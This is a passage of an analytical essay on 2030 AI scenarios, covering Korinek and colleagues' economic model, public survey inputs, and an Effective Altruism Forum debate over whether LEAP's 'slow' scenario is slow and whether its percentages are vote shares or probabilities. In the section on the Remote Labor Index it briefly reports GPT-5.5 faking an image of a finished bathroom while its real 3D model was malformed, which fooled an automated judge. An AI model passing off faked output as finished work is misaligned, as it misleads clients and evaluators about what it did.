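| Tasks affected | Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion | How much of the work on those tasks is done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per task | Rise in productivity on work done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Automation share | Share of AI-performed work that AI does outright instead of helping a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
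| New tasks | New human tasks created for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Job search | Effectiveness of a search outside one's own occupational group, where 1 means no disadvantage | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Hiring speed | Share of missing jobs that growing occupations advertise each month | 10% | 25% | 50% |

All three scenarios start from the same estimates that, in mid-2026, AI affects 14% of tasks and performs 10% of the work on them. For 2030, the share of tasks affected ranges from the low end to near the high end of an earlier study's ratings of what AI could feasibly do. Diffusion in 2030 and the last four inputs are assumptions, although past data inform some of those four. For instance, the modest scenario's job-search value comes from how often unemployed people switched occupational groups in 2010–19. Hiring speed is the only input that becomes more favourable to displaced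 workers as the scenarios become more extreme.

#### From the inputs to GDP

In the substantial scenario, AI affects 30% of tasks and performs 40% of the work on them, so it does 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% of the economy's work. The model expresses the 57% productivity gain as a natural logarithm, ln(1.57) = 0.45. Korinek and colleagues give an approximate formula for output per worker that adds two gains and subtracts two offsets. The table gives the results in log points, which are close to percentages when small.

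| Effect on output per worker | Calculation | Log points |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes the work it does more productive | 0.12 × 0.45 | +5.40 |
| Capital takes over human work, less the new human tasks | 0.12 × 0.75 × (1 − 0.25) | +6.75 |
| Some spending shifts back to human tasks | 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.054 | −2.03 |
| Capital becomes more expensive | 0.5 × (0.4 / 0.6) × 0.045 | −1.50 |
| Total | | +8.62 |

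The second effect occurs because capital, such as computers running AI, takes over a task and frees the people who did it to work elsewhere. In the last two rows, 0.5 reflects how hard it is to replace one kind of task with another. If AI makes contract review very cheap, customers still need the other work that goes into a deal, so spending shifts towards that work. Before AI, capital receives 0.4 of national income and labour receives 0.6. The last number, 0.045, is the rise in the rental price of capital, which the model calculates from the extra demand for capital.

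A total of 8.62 log points is a GDP increase of about 9.0%. The full model gives 8.3%. It replaces the approximation with exact equations and adds a small boost from faster research, but subtracts the output lost while displaced workers look for jobs. Economy-wide productivity, measured after allowing for extra labour and capital, rises by only 3.1%. Most of the rest of the GDP gain comes from a capital stock 13.8% larger than it would have been without AI.

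The same model produces these results for all three scenarios:

| At the start of 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The GDP gain is about 20 times larger in the extreme scenario than in the modest one, although no single input differs by nearly that much. Tasks affected, diffusion and the logarithmic gain per task are each between 2.5 and 3 times larger, and the model multiplies them (2.5 × 3 × 2.7 is about 20). In the extreme scenario, automation also rises and new human tasks disappear. As in the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, almost all the assumptions change in the same direction at once.

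Other mixtures are possible, including one in which labour income falls. Korinek and colleagues kept the substantial scenario's capability, diffusion and productivity gain but used the extreme values for automation, new tasks and job search, and made capital harder to expand. GDP still rose by 7.2%, slightly less than in the substantial scenario, but labour income fell by an amount equal to 4.3% of what GDP would have been without AI. Most workers would probably find this world a good deal worse than the substantial scenario, which the GDP figures alone would not show.

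#### What anchors the range

Korinek and colleagues say that their three scenarios broadly match the range of published estimates. The modest scenario's result is slightly above an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu. The substantial scenario corresponds to forecasts that banks and consultancies circulated in 2023, which put extra labour productivity growth at roughly 1.5 percentage points a year. The extreme scenario lies well beyond those forecasts and is closer to studies of AI that matches human abilities in general, and to narratives such as *AI 2027*. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say that none can yet be ruled out.

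The scenarios' match to the literature makes it somewhat less likely that their range reflects only one team's opinions. But the team is not independent of that literature, since Korinek co-wrote studies used as comparisons for both the substantial and the extreme scenarios. The 2023 forecasts also predate much of the recent progress in AI. Agreement on a GDP figure does not confirm the inputs, because many combinations of capability, diffusion and productivity would produce the same 8.3%.

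The model also limits how extreme the results can be by leaving out rapid advances in robotics and any feedback from faster research to faster automation. Even in the extreme scenario, extra research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6%, which the authors regard as probably a lower bound. It also omits events that could lower GDP, such as financial crises, catastrophes, and recessions caused by laid-off workers cutting their spending. The 32% figure is therefore neither an upper limit on AI's effect on GDP nor a safe estimate of what very capable AI would deliver.

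The results also depend heavily on how easily the economy can add capital, but Korinek and colleagues use the same value for this in all three scenarios and test alternatives separately. In the extreme scenario, the GDP gain falls to 21.3% if capital is scarce and rises to 43.3% if capital is unlimited at an unchanged return. That range of 22 percentage points is more than three times the gap between the modest and substantial scenarios, even though AI's capabilities are the same in both cases.

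### Asking the public for inputs

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. Respondents answered questions about the model's inputs, and the model calculated what their answers implied for the economy. Unlike respondents in the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys, they did not see the scenarios or assign probabilities to them.

Respondents answered five questions. They said when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing routine business emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. They estimated how much of the work that AI can do would actually be done with AI, and how much time that would save. They also said whether AI would do the work alone or with a person, and how long a displaced worker would take to find a job in a new occupation.

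The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030. The authors count each task as an equal share of cognitive work, assume that 5% of that work will still need a person physically present, and multiply by the share of the workforce in cognitive occupations. This gives 6/8 × 0.95 × 0.62 = 0.44, so AI affects 44% of the economy's tasks, which falls between the substantial and extreme scenarios. The other medians were 40% for diffusion, 47% for automation, about a third for time saved, and about eight months for a displaced worker's job search.

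Korinek and colleagues then ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who had answered all five questions. For inputs the survey did not cover, such as new tasks and the supply of capital, they used the substantial scenario's values. The median GDP gain was 8.6%, close to the substantial scenario's 8.3%, and the middle half of the results fell between 3% and 19%. These figures are calculated from respondents' answers and are not the public's own GDP forecasts, because the survey did not ask about GDP.

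Asking people about each input separately has two advantages over asking them to choose a scenario: they don't have to know any economics, and their answers show which inputs they disagree about. For example, about 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time, even on tasks that suit it, while 49% expected it to cut the time at least in half.

The method's weak point is how it converts survey answers into model inputs. It gives writing emails the same weight as making a Nobel-level discovery, although far more people write emails as part of their job. In the same survey, workers in cognitive occupations also estimated how much of their own working time would go to tasks that AI could do about as well by 2030. Their median answer was 27%, compared with 71% from the list of eight tasks. Multiplying 27% by the same 0.62 implies that AI affects about 17% of the economy's tasks, less than in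 the modest scenario. People may underestimate the threat to their own jobs, or they may know those jobs better than they know AI. Either way, the public's apparent position depends on which question the model uses.

### Where the distance between scenarios comes from

The spread of the OECD's scenarios depends on how much the OECD assumes the current trend will change. If each doubling took 10% longer than the last instead of 30%, the reconstruction above would give software tasks of roughly 150 hours in Progress Slows, three times as long as in the 30% case. Past data can't show how much the trend will slow, so the gap between "slows" and "continues" is largely a matter of judgment.

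The spread of the UK scenarios comes from the choice of uncertainties, the ends of the scales and the search for contrasting futures. People who agreed completely about how capable AI will be could still write scenarios with very different economies, such as Slow Burn and Open Frontier. If public health had been a seventh uncertainty, the scenarios would probably have differed in that too, without anyone being less certain about AI.

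The Anthropic Institute builds its range from economists' published estimates. A new group of studies predicting explosive growth would therefore justify a higher extreme scenario, even if the evidence about AI stayed the same. The range would also leave out any possibility that those economists all neglected.

Unlike the narrative methods, the model lets users change one input at a time. If every input keeps its value from the substantial scenario except the share of tasks that AI affects, which varies from the modest 20% to the extreme 50%, the approximate formula gives a GDP gain of about 6% to 15%. That spread is roughly 10 percentage points, compared with 31 in the published scenarios. Most of the difference between modest and extreme therefore comes from assumptions about how widely people use AI, how much is gained from each use and what happens to the workers, all of which the authors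 raised or lowered together with capability.

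## Is the slow scenario slow?

The lowest scenario in a set describes the least progress that respondents read about before they answer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's set, this scenario already includes robots that load dishwashers and AI that does half of all day-long freelance software jobs. In November 2025, users of the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI, began arguing about whether this scenario should be called "slow".

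### One text, two readings

A user called Yarrow started the argument with *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. She wrote that the slow scenario describes "either nearly AGI or AGI outright", because its AI largely automates the work of research assistants, software engineers, musicians and travel agents, among others. She would have made the lowest option one where AI stagnates until 2031 or makes only modest gains.

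Tereick, who disclosed his role in the institute's funding, by contrast read the same text as describing AI that does some of the tasks in these jobs without replacing the people who hold them. He thought most of the listed abilities seemed close to those of 2025 systems. Murphy reported that some people thought AI had already achieved the slow scenario, but Crisford found that hard to believe. If AI can match a human assistant at any well-scoped task of an hour or less, Crisford asked, what happens when he tells his assistant to solve puzzles from ARC-2, a reasoning benchmark?

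Yarrow later suggested that such disagreements arise because some readers treat the abilities in a scenario as a complete list, while others treat them as examples of many more. On the first reading, the slow scenario's AI is a collection of useful tools. On the second, an AI that writes software, settles complaints and books holidays can presumably do most other short office tasks too, which is much closer to general intelligence. The sentence about hour-long tasks supports Yarrow's reading because it covers a whole class of work, but the scenario's limits support Tereick's, since the AI's novels still need heavy rewriting and it rarely solves hard problems in new ways.

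"AGI outright" is too strong even by Yarrow's own definition. She requires an AGI to keep learning from experience, to learn efficiently from little data and to plan at several levels, and the slow scenario mentions none of these. But her complaint doesn't depend on the label. The scenario describes progress in several domains at once, and nobody in the discussion showed that the set contained a description of stagnation. (Yarrow had a strong view of her own. She put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000.)

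### Does "best matching" solve the problem?

The institute's defenders answered that the set does cover stagnation, because the slow scenario is the closest match for any world with less progress than it describes.

Yarrow replied that this wording does not remove an anchor, meaning a number or description that pulls people's judgments towards itself. A panelist might expect AI in 2030 to be only a little better than in 2025, then read that dishwasher-loading robots belong to the slow scenario. If she takes this as a hint about what informed people expect, she may decide she has been too pessimistic and move ten points from slow to moderate. Murphy is probably right that the panel was sophisticated enough to understand the wording, but a panelist can understand "best matching" perfectly and still change her answer because of the options.

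Tereick also argued that if most experts had found even the progress described in the slow scenario far-fetched, they should have given the scenario much more than 28%, because it also includes every future with less progress. Yarrow objected that a figure of 95% could equally have served as evidence that panelists had seen past the framing. She compared the argument to judging a drug from a trial without a control group.

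She is right that we can't tell from the 28% what the same people would have answered if stagnation had been an option. Tereick conceded this, and claimed only that most respondents didn't seem to find the slow scenario wildly off as a lower bound. That narrower claim is reasonable, since a panel that shared Yarrow's expectations would probably not have put 72% on the two higher scenarios. Measuring how the options affected the answers would require an experiment with different versions of the question, and Murphy said that LEAP was including tests of framing.

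### The robot in the kitchen

In December 2025 Yarrow added evidence from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The site's median forecast for the arrival of a reliable, general household robot was mid-2032, about a year and a half after the slow scenario's deadline. She considers Metaculus optimistic about AI, so she concluded that the slow scenario requires too much.

The slow scenario and the Metaculus question describe different robots. The slow scenario's robot does two chores, slowly, in a consistent environment and with occasional human guidance, so it is neither general nor especially reliable. Any robot that satisfied the Metaculus question could presumably do those two chores, so the slow scenario's robot should arrive no later than the Metaculus one. It could arrive in 2028 or 2031 without contradicting the Metaculus forecast.

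Even if the descriptions were identical, a median of mid-2032 would still allow perhaps a one-in-three chance that the robot arrives by the end of 2030. The comparison is more favourable to Yarrow if respondents go by the scenario's opening summary, in which AI does "relatively standard tasks" that people do at home in 2025, because that sounds like a more general machine than the one described later. She acknowledged that the comparison depends on interpretation.

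Scenario sets from 2026 support her better than Metaculus does. In the OECD's Progress Slows scenario, as summarised in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI can handle physical tasks only in limited, controlled environments such as factories and laboratories. The UK government's Slow Burn scenario restricts robots in much the same way. Neither scenario mentions robots working in people's kitchens. LEAP's slow scenario therefore assumes more from household robots than Progress Slows, the OECD's second-lowest scenario, does.

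Robots were already fairly close to the slow scenario at the start of 2026. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best systems could follow an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" and carry out the steps in an unfamiliar but controlled environment. They still did poorly with oddly shaped objects and unexpected events. These weaknesses matter somewhat less in the slow scenario, which allows a consistent environment and some human help, but the robot must still manage the chores in actual homes with only occasional guidance. A successful demonstration does not show how often someone would have to intervene in everyday use, so the evidence did not establish that robots could already do this.

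The cost rule makes little difference here, because it ignores the price of the robot's hardware.

### Half of the eight-hour software jobs

The slow scenario's most measurable claim is that AI can handle roughly half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person about eight hours. METR's estimate of a 50% success rate in February 2026 on tasks that take people 12 hours would put AI past that threshold on a simple count of successes, since eight-hour tasks should be somewhat easier.

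The evidence goes out of date quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, put the task length at which models succeed half the time at just over two hours, because it relied on tests of earlier models. It also reported that models with 50% success at 2.5 hours fell below 25% at four hours, so they would have failed the great majority of eight-hour jobs. Someone who checked the slow scenario against that report would have reached the opposite conclusion from someone who used METR's estimate for the same month.

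METR's 50% figure does not satisfy the reliability rule, though. Even the preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached only 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% success, less than half the required length. The newest models may do better. Benchmark tasks also tend to be tidier than paid ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that METR's tasks lack complications such as incomplete information, and describes another study in which an agent's working code still needed considerable human effort before a real project could use it.

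#### A test with paid projects

The Remote Labor Index is closer to market work because it consists of 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. Human judges decide whether an AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. When Diamond, Yue and colleagues (2025) introduced the index, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Less than eight months after the index's launch, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Yanakiev (2026) reports in *Can AI agents replace freelancers?* that this was still the top score on the public leaderboard on 7 September 2026.

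A rate of 15.8% is well below half, but the projects differ from the scenario's jobs. They cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation and graphic design as well as software, and they are longer. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total at more than 6,000 hours of professional work, an average of about 25 hours per project.

The difference in length may matter less than it seems, because the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. Limiting the index to eight-hour projects would therefore not necessarily raise the score, but limiting it to software might, since the Center lists coding among the work that current models can finish in minutes. The index thus gives little support to the idea that AI can do half of *all* freelance work, and it doesn't settle the scenario's claim about software.

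The result depended on human judgment. The Center built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models. On newer models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people passed 8.33%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a finished bathroom, while its actual 3D model was malformed. A judge that looked only at the picture would miss the malformed model, which a client would notice on opening the file.

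The cost rule can also be applied to these projects. Scale AI reports that the freelancers earned $143,991 in total, or about $600 per project. The Center gave Fable 5 a budget of at most $150 per attempt, so on average the computing cost no more than a quarter of the human's pay, and the AI comfortably meets the rule.

The scenario has separate rules for cost and reliability, but an unreliable system can easily be expensive for a client. At $150 an attempt and a success rate of 15.8%, each acceptable result could cost up to about $950 in computing. The client would also have to pay someone to check which results were acceptable. If the AI always succeeded on the same recognisable types of project, the client could send it only those and pay $150 each.

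Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, warn that even high scores on such tests would not imply that AI can take over whole professions, because the tasks are well defined and self-contained. The slow scenario claims less than that, since freelance jobs are often self-contained too, and AI could do half of the eight-hour ones while engineers still decided what to build. This supports Tereick's reading of the software sentence over Yarrow's. By late 2026, AI probably matched that sentence's description if succeeding half the time is enough, but it did not clearly do so at a professional's level of reliability.

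### Complaints, songs and errands

The customer-service claim is harder to check because "resolve" can mean several things. If a company's chatbot closes 70 of every 100 complaints without a human, but 25 of those customers gave up, it resolved only 45, and the scenario requires it to resolve most. Companies can easily collect the share of conversations that never reach a human, but that share would include the customers who gave up. A fair test would follow customers afterwards and compare them with customers served by experienced staff.

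The song claim needs a different test, in which listeners rate AI songs and major-label songs without knowing which are which. The claim holds if the average ratings are equal. It would be good evidence if listeners couldn't tell the two apart, but the claim doesn't require this, since people might recognise an AI song and like it just as much. One excellent song out of 500 attempts would show that AI can make such a song, but the reliability rule requires AI to do so about as dependably as professionals. The Center for AI Safety found that current models still couldn't transcribe music, but composing is a different skill, so the song claim also remains open.

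There is evidence that AI in 2025 still fell short of the slow scenario on errands of up to an hour. In Progress Stalls, Hobbs and colleagues assumed a single doubling, which brought task lengths to only three minutes for using a computer to achieve a goal and four for navigating websites. The 2025 levels were therefore about half as long. Booking a family holiday depends on both skills. Anyone who thought in 2025 that AI had already achieved the slow scenario must have been thinking of drafting emails and collecting articles.

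Agents have improved since. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety gave the models it tested a full desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and they completed some real commissions with it. But the Center still described computer use as agents' weakest area. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a pop-up advertisement on a website can derail an entire task. The reliability rule holds agents to the standard of a competent human assistant, who would close the pop-up and carry on.

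The five claims therefore don't settle the argument for either side. In late 2026, AI was near the slow scenario in software and probably short of it in errands and household robots. But it may already have reached or passed one of the scenario's limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI systems that have designed new proteins for medical use and discovered algorithms more efficient than long-standing human ones. The slow scenario allows such solutions only "rarely", and readers can disagree about how many examples still count as rare.

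### The lowest scenario in other sets

Other authors chose very different starting points. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public guide to Korinek and colleagues' model, compares the economic effect of its lowest scenario to that of the internet. That scenario doesn't list what AI can do, so readers can compare only its economic assumptions with the other scenarios.

| Set | Lowest scenario | Progress from AI at the time of writing | Digital work in 2030 | Physical work in 2030 |
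|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, 2025 (Murphy and colleagues) | Slow progress | Some, in most domains | Half of 8-hour freelance software jobs; assistant tasks of up to an hour | Coffee and dishwashers in some homes, with occasional help |
| OECD, February 2026 (Hobbs and colleagues) | Progress Stalls | Almost none | Software tasks of 4 hours at 50% success, with substantial human help on most work | Simple tasks in heavily controlled settings |
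| UK government, June 2026 | Slow Burn | Substantial, with a slowdown after 2028 | Better than experts at software engineering; on par with an assistant at well-scoped tasks | Repetitive precision work in places such as factories |
| Anthropic Institute, September 2026 (Anthropic) | Modest | AI affects 20% of the economy's tasks, up from 14% | 35% more productivity on work done with AI | Outside the model |

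Only the OECD offers a stagnation scenario of the kind Yarrow wanted, and the experts it consulted agreed that the evidence could not rule it out. Leaving stagnation out of a set of scenarios is therefore a choice, and one that many experts would not have required. The UK government made that choice openly, listing as a key finding that AI capabilities will continue to increase.

The UK row combines fast and slow progress by LEAP's standards. In Slow Burn, AI outperforms experts at software engineering and writes nearly all code, which is close to LEAP's *rapid* scenario, where no human freelancer can outperform AI. But Slow Burn's robots are less capable than those in LEAP's slow scenario. A panelist who was certain Slow Burn would come true might have trouble choosing among LEAP's three scenarios, even though both sets describe the same year.

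However, some of the wording is nearly identical. Both sets compare AI with "a competent human assistant" and give factory robots tasks that need precision but little adaptability. UK officials may have drawn on LEAP's text, or both may have drawn on a common source, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the two teams reached the same idea of slow progress independently.

The lowest scenario can also be too low. Anthropic reports that some of the economists who reviewed the model felt the modest scenario understates what the data already show. But Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) points out that the scenarios leave out political obstacles, such as opposition to data centres and demands to pause AI development. A long pause could keep AI's effects below even the modest scenario.

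### What happens to "slow" between surveys

LEAP and Slow Burn differ on software partly because they date from different years. Murphy and colleagues surveyed their panel in the summer of 2025, and the UK government published its scenarios a year later, when software that had seemed impressive had become ordinary. LEAP's description of 2030 is fixed, so it implies less further progress as AI improves.

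METR's measurements show how fast this can happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts AI in 2025 at software tasks of about 30 minutes with 80% success. Reaching eight hours from there takes a 16-fold increase, or four doublings. At the report's rate of one doubling every seven months, AI would get there in 28 months, around the end of 2027. So the slow scenario's software threshold was well below the trend even when the first panelists read it. By May 2026, the Mythos preview was only about 1.4 doublings away. (At professional reliability, both distances would be longer.)

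The shift can occur within a single survey. Morningstar, a financial research company, reports that the economic study ran from October 2025 to February 2026. During those months, the estimated length of software tasks that AI could complete half the time rose from about two hours to 12. Economists who answered in October and February read the same slow scenario, but AI had changed considerably in between.

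Keeping the text fixed makes forecasts from different waves comparable. If a panelist's probability for the slow scenario falls from 30% to 15% between two waves, she has changed her mind about the same description of 2030. Progress she already fully expected should not change her answer much. If each wave used new descriptions, nobody could tell whether she had changed her mind or was responding to the new wording.

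The answer is misleading if readers treat it as a forecast of speed. Suppose AI reaches the moderate scenario's level in 2028 and a panelist is convinced that it will then stop improving. She should still answer "moderate", because "slow" would by then describe AI less capable than what already exists. A headline saying that experts now expect moderate rather than slow progress would get her view backwards, since she expects no further progress.

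Forecasts that assume a scenario have the same problem. If the Forecasting Research Institute in 2028 repeats its 2026 questions about risks under slow progress, forecasters may have to assume either that AI loses abilities or that it stops improving. Readers could then learn little about whether slow progress had become more dangerous by comparing the two sets of answers.

Yarrow's preferred option would have the same problem. A scenario in which AI in 2030 is no better than in 2025 was already out of date for software by February 2026. If it were rewritten as "no better than today" at each wave, it would still describe the same rate of progress, but the level of capability it described would rise every time. The UK government takes this approach by telling readers to interpret its scales relative to AI's current state, so a score of 1 in the 2026 set describes more capable AI than a 1 would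 have in 2023.

In its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists when the rapid scenario would arrive. The scenario's description can stay fixed for this question, because the answer still makes sense if AI gets there early. The same wave was the first to repeat a question from the summer of 2025, one about AI's impact on society by 2040. Experts and superforecasters both expected a larger impact than they had nine months earlier. The answer options were levels of impact, and none was called "slow", so the increase does not depend on how panelists understood that word at either date.

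## What do the percentages given to the three scenarios measure?

Murphy and colleagues asked LEAP's panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match for AI progress by 2030, not how likely each scenario was. The average expert's forecast of this future vote was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced these figures as the chances of each scenario, but the share of the vote that experts expect a scenario to get can be quite far from its probability.

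### Why ask about a vote?

Unlike most forecasting questions, the question of which scenario the world of 2030 will match has no objective test. Anyone can check a forecast of US economic growth against official statistics, but no official statistic will show whether the world matched the moderate scenario. Informed people may disagree about that, just as they disagreed in 2025 about whether AI had already achieved the slow scenario.

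Researchers can check the forecasts against the panel's vote, even if nobody can prove that the panel judged the world correctly. Suppose that in December 2030 the panel splits 20% for slow, 55% for moderate and 25% for rapid. Researchers can square the gap between each forecast percentage and the result, then add up the squares. A lower total is better. A panelist who had forecast 25%, 50% and 25% would score 5² + 5² + 0² = 50, while one who had forecast 60%, 30% and 10% would score 40² + 25² + 15² = 2,450.

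Researchers call this intersubjective resolution, because a group's judgment settles a question that measurement can't. Some LEAP forecasters may also be judges, which would give them a small incentive to vote for whatever they predicted, though one vote among several hundred can hardly change the result.

### How a vote share differs from a probability

A panelist who wants a good score under this rule should report the vote share she expects. To find it for the rapid scenario, she takes each possible future, multiplies its probability by the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" in it, and adds up the results:

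Expected share for rapid = Σ (probability of a future × share choosing rapid in that future)

Very different beliefs can lead to the same number, or nearly the same.

| What the respondent believes | Expected share for rapid | Chance that rapid wins the vote |
|---|---|---|
| The panel will certainly split evenly between moderate and rapid | 1 × 50% = 50% | None outright; it will tie |
| The panel will be unanimous, with even odds on moderate or rapid | 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 0% = 50% | 50% |
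| The panel will certainly vote 51% rapid and 49% moderate | 1 × 51% = 51% | 100% |

The respondent in the top row may have no doubts about how AI will develop, if she is sure that software will advance quickly and robots slowly. The respondent in the middle row has no idea what will happen, but expects everyone to classify the outcome in the same way. Both answer 50%, and a planner who saw only that number couldn't tell them apart.

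An expected share is sure to equal the scenario's probability only if the panel would unanimously choose the correct scenario in every future. The share choosing "rapid" is then 100% in every rapid future and 0% in all the others, so the expected share equals the probability of a rapid future. Yarrow, who first noticed the problem, compared it to an election. In an election model, a candidate with an expected 55% of the vote may have a 70% or 90% chance of winning, but certainly not a 55% chance.

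### Three questions behind one number

Yarrow had trouble persuading the institute of this and passed the argument to titotal, another writer on the Effective Altruism Forum. In an analysis of the episode, titotal distinguished three questions that the institute had treated as one.

| Question | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| What is the probability that progress will be rapid? | The report's main text, which presented the answers this way |
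| What is the probability that the panel will most commonly choose "rapid"? | A footnote, as titotal read it |
| What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"? | The survey |

To show how the answers can differ, titotal imagined an expert who gives rapid progress a probability of 23%. She thinks the panel would choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress really were rapid, and with 20% probability if it weren't. Her probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36, so she should answer 36% if asked about the panel's verdict, although she thinks rapid progress is only 23% likely. If the panel had a 10% chance of being wrong whether or not progress was rapid, her answer would be 28%.

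The same arithmetic works for vote shares if 90% and 10% are the proportions of panelists who would choose "rapid" in each case. It can also convert an expected vote share into a probability. If one panelist in ten is mistaken either way, an expected vote share of 23% implies a probability of (0.23 − 0.10) / 0.80, or about 16%. Expected mistakes pull vote shares towards the middle, so an unlikely scenario gets a larger share than its probability. This example has only two options, and nobody knows how many mistakes the real panelists expected, but it shows that the wording alone could account for a seven-point difference.

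Scattered mistakes by panelists have less effect on the answer to a question about the panel's most common choice. If nine panelists in ten recognise rapid progress when it happens, "rapid" wins the vote just as surely as it would with all ten. The probability that "rapid" wins then stays at 23%, while its expected share of the vote rises to 28%. The two kinds of answer differ most when the panel is divided for good reasons. A respondent who is certain the panel will vote 60% for moderate and 40% for rapid should put rapid's share at 40% but its chance of winning at zero.

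#### Which answer scores best?

The best answer to the vote-share question also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the expert again has a 23% probability, and 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid and 20% if it weren't.

| Her answer for rapid | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,127 | 16.1 |
| 23% | 1,039 | 17.7 |
| 36% | 868 | 24.7 |

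Squared error penalises large misses heavily, so her best answer is the weighted average of the possible vote shares, 36%. Under absolute error, a miss of 20 points is twice as bad as one of 10, so her best answer is the share she thinks most likely, 20%. Neither rule makes her actual belief about AI, 23%, the best answer. According to titotal, LEAP uses squared error.

titotal pointed out that few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and did not end with a reminder of what to estimate. One superforecaster who took part said on the forum that he had answered the wrong question. The institute also excluded a different question, about students' use of AI, because so many respondents misread it. So some panelists probably gave vote shares and others probabilities, and the average of 23%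 combines the two in unknown proportions.

### The institute's defence and its correction

The institute gave titotal three arguments in its defence. First, it wanted to measure who forecasts accurately, which requires a question with a checkable answer. Second, it trusted the panel as a whole more than any single member. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote both the LEAP report and the economic study, gave the example of a stubborn expert called Bob, who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Bob's own verdict is uninformative, but he may still predict his colleagues' votes well, and researchers can reward him for doing so. Third, Karger thought the problem had no large effect on the report, because each of its five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence.

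On accuracy, titotal agreed that questions with checkable answers are valuable, but still wanted to know what the experts believed. The example of Bob was less convincing, because readers can't separate a respondent's view of AI from her view of the panel when she gives only one number. Someone who expects half the panel to choose "rapid" might think that rapid progress is 50% likely and trust the panel to recognise it, or might think that the panel votes at random. titotal proposed asking separately for each scenario's probability, the probability that it would be the panel's most common choice, and the share of panelists who would recognise rapid progress if it happened.

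The defence explains why the institute asked about a vote, but it doesn't justify reporting the answers as the chance of a scenario. By December 2025 the institute had corrected three passages in the report and the announcement on the forum. Both now state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario.

Karger's point about the size of the problem is fair, since it affected one of 18 questions and titotal did not claim that it undermined the others. But only a few of the 18 were about AI progress in general, and the announcement had cited this one twice. The correction also couldn't establish what each panelist had meant by her answer.

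### What goes missing without "best matching"

Yarrow had also complained that the report sometimes gave the percentages without the words "best matching", as if they were the chances that a scenario would come true as written. The institute quickly accepted this complaint.

Other LEAP answers show how much the omission matters. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. The moderate scenario requires far more, since its AI can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days. Its software threshold should therefore have a probability below 50%, and the rapid scenario's should be lower still. Yet in February 2026 the median LEAP expert gave the slow scenario only 23.7%, which leaves roughly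 three quarters for the other two.

These answers are compatible if panelists expected worlds that resemble the moderate scenario without reaching all its thresholds. The comparison is only rough, because it relies on medians and the surveys were two months apart. Reading the February figures as a three-in-four chance that AI will do nearly all week-long software jobs by 2030 would greatly overstate the panel's forecast.

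Karger and colleagues still used the shorthand in 2026, in their summary of the economic study. They write that economists assign a 14% chance to the rapid scenario "materializing", which leaves out both the panel and the fact that the scenario only has to be the closest match. Elsewhere they give a 47% probability that the moderate scenario would most closely match the world in 2030, which leaves out only the panel.

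### What experts said in the 2026 surveys

The economic study asked for probabilities using titotal's second question, the one about the panel's most common choice. LEAP panelists answered an abridged version of the same survey between 9 February and 2 March 2026. Karger and colleagues compare the two sets of answers but don't reprint LEAP's wording, though the abridged version presumably kept the question about the most common choice.

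The table gives median probabilities in per cent, with the range of the middle half of respondents in brackets. "AI experts" are people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy.

| Group | Survey | Respondents | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All experts | Economic study | 121 | 30.0 (18.0–60.0) | 50.0 (30.0–60.0) | 10.0 (5.0–20.0) |
| | LEAP | 231 | 23.7 (11.5–30.9) | 50.2 (40.0–60.0) | 20.0 (10.0–30.0) |
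| Economists | Economic study | 69 | 39.9 (17.4–60.0) | 50.0 (30.0–62.6) | 10.0 (7.3–20.0) |
| | LEAP | 54 | 25.0 (15.0–40.0) | 50.0 (40.0–60.0) | 20.0 (10.0–30.0) |
| AI experts | Economic study | 52 | 30.0 (16.5–60.0) | 50.0 (30.0–60.0) | 15.0 (5.0–20.0) |
| | LEAP | 126 | 20.0 (10.0–30.0) | 55.0 (45.0–60.5) | 23.0 (12.0–30.0) |
| Computer scientists | LEAP | 51 | 25.0 (15.0–30.9) | 51.4 (45.0–64.3) | 15.0 (10.0–25.0) |
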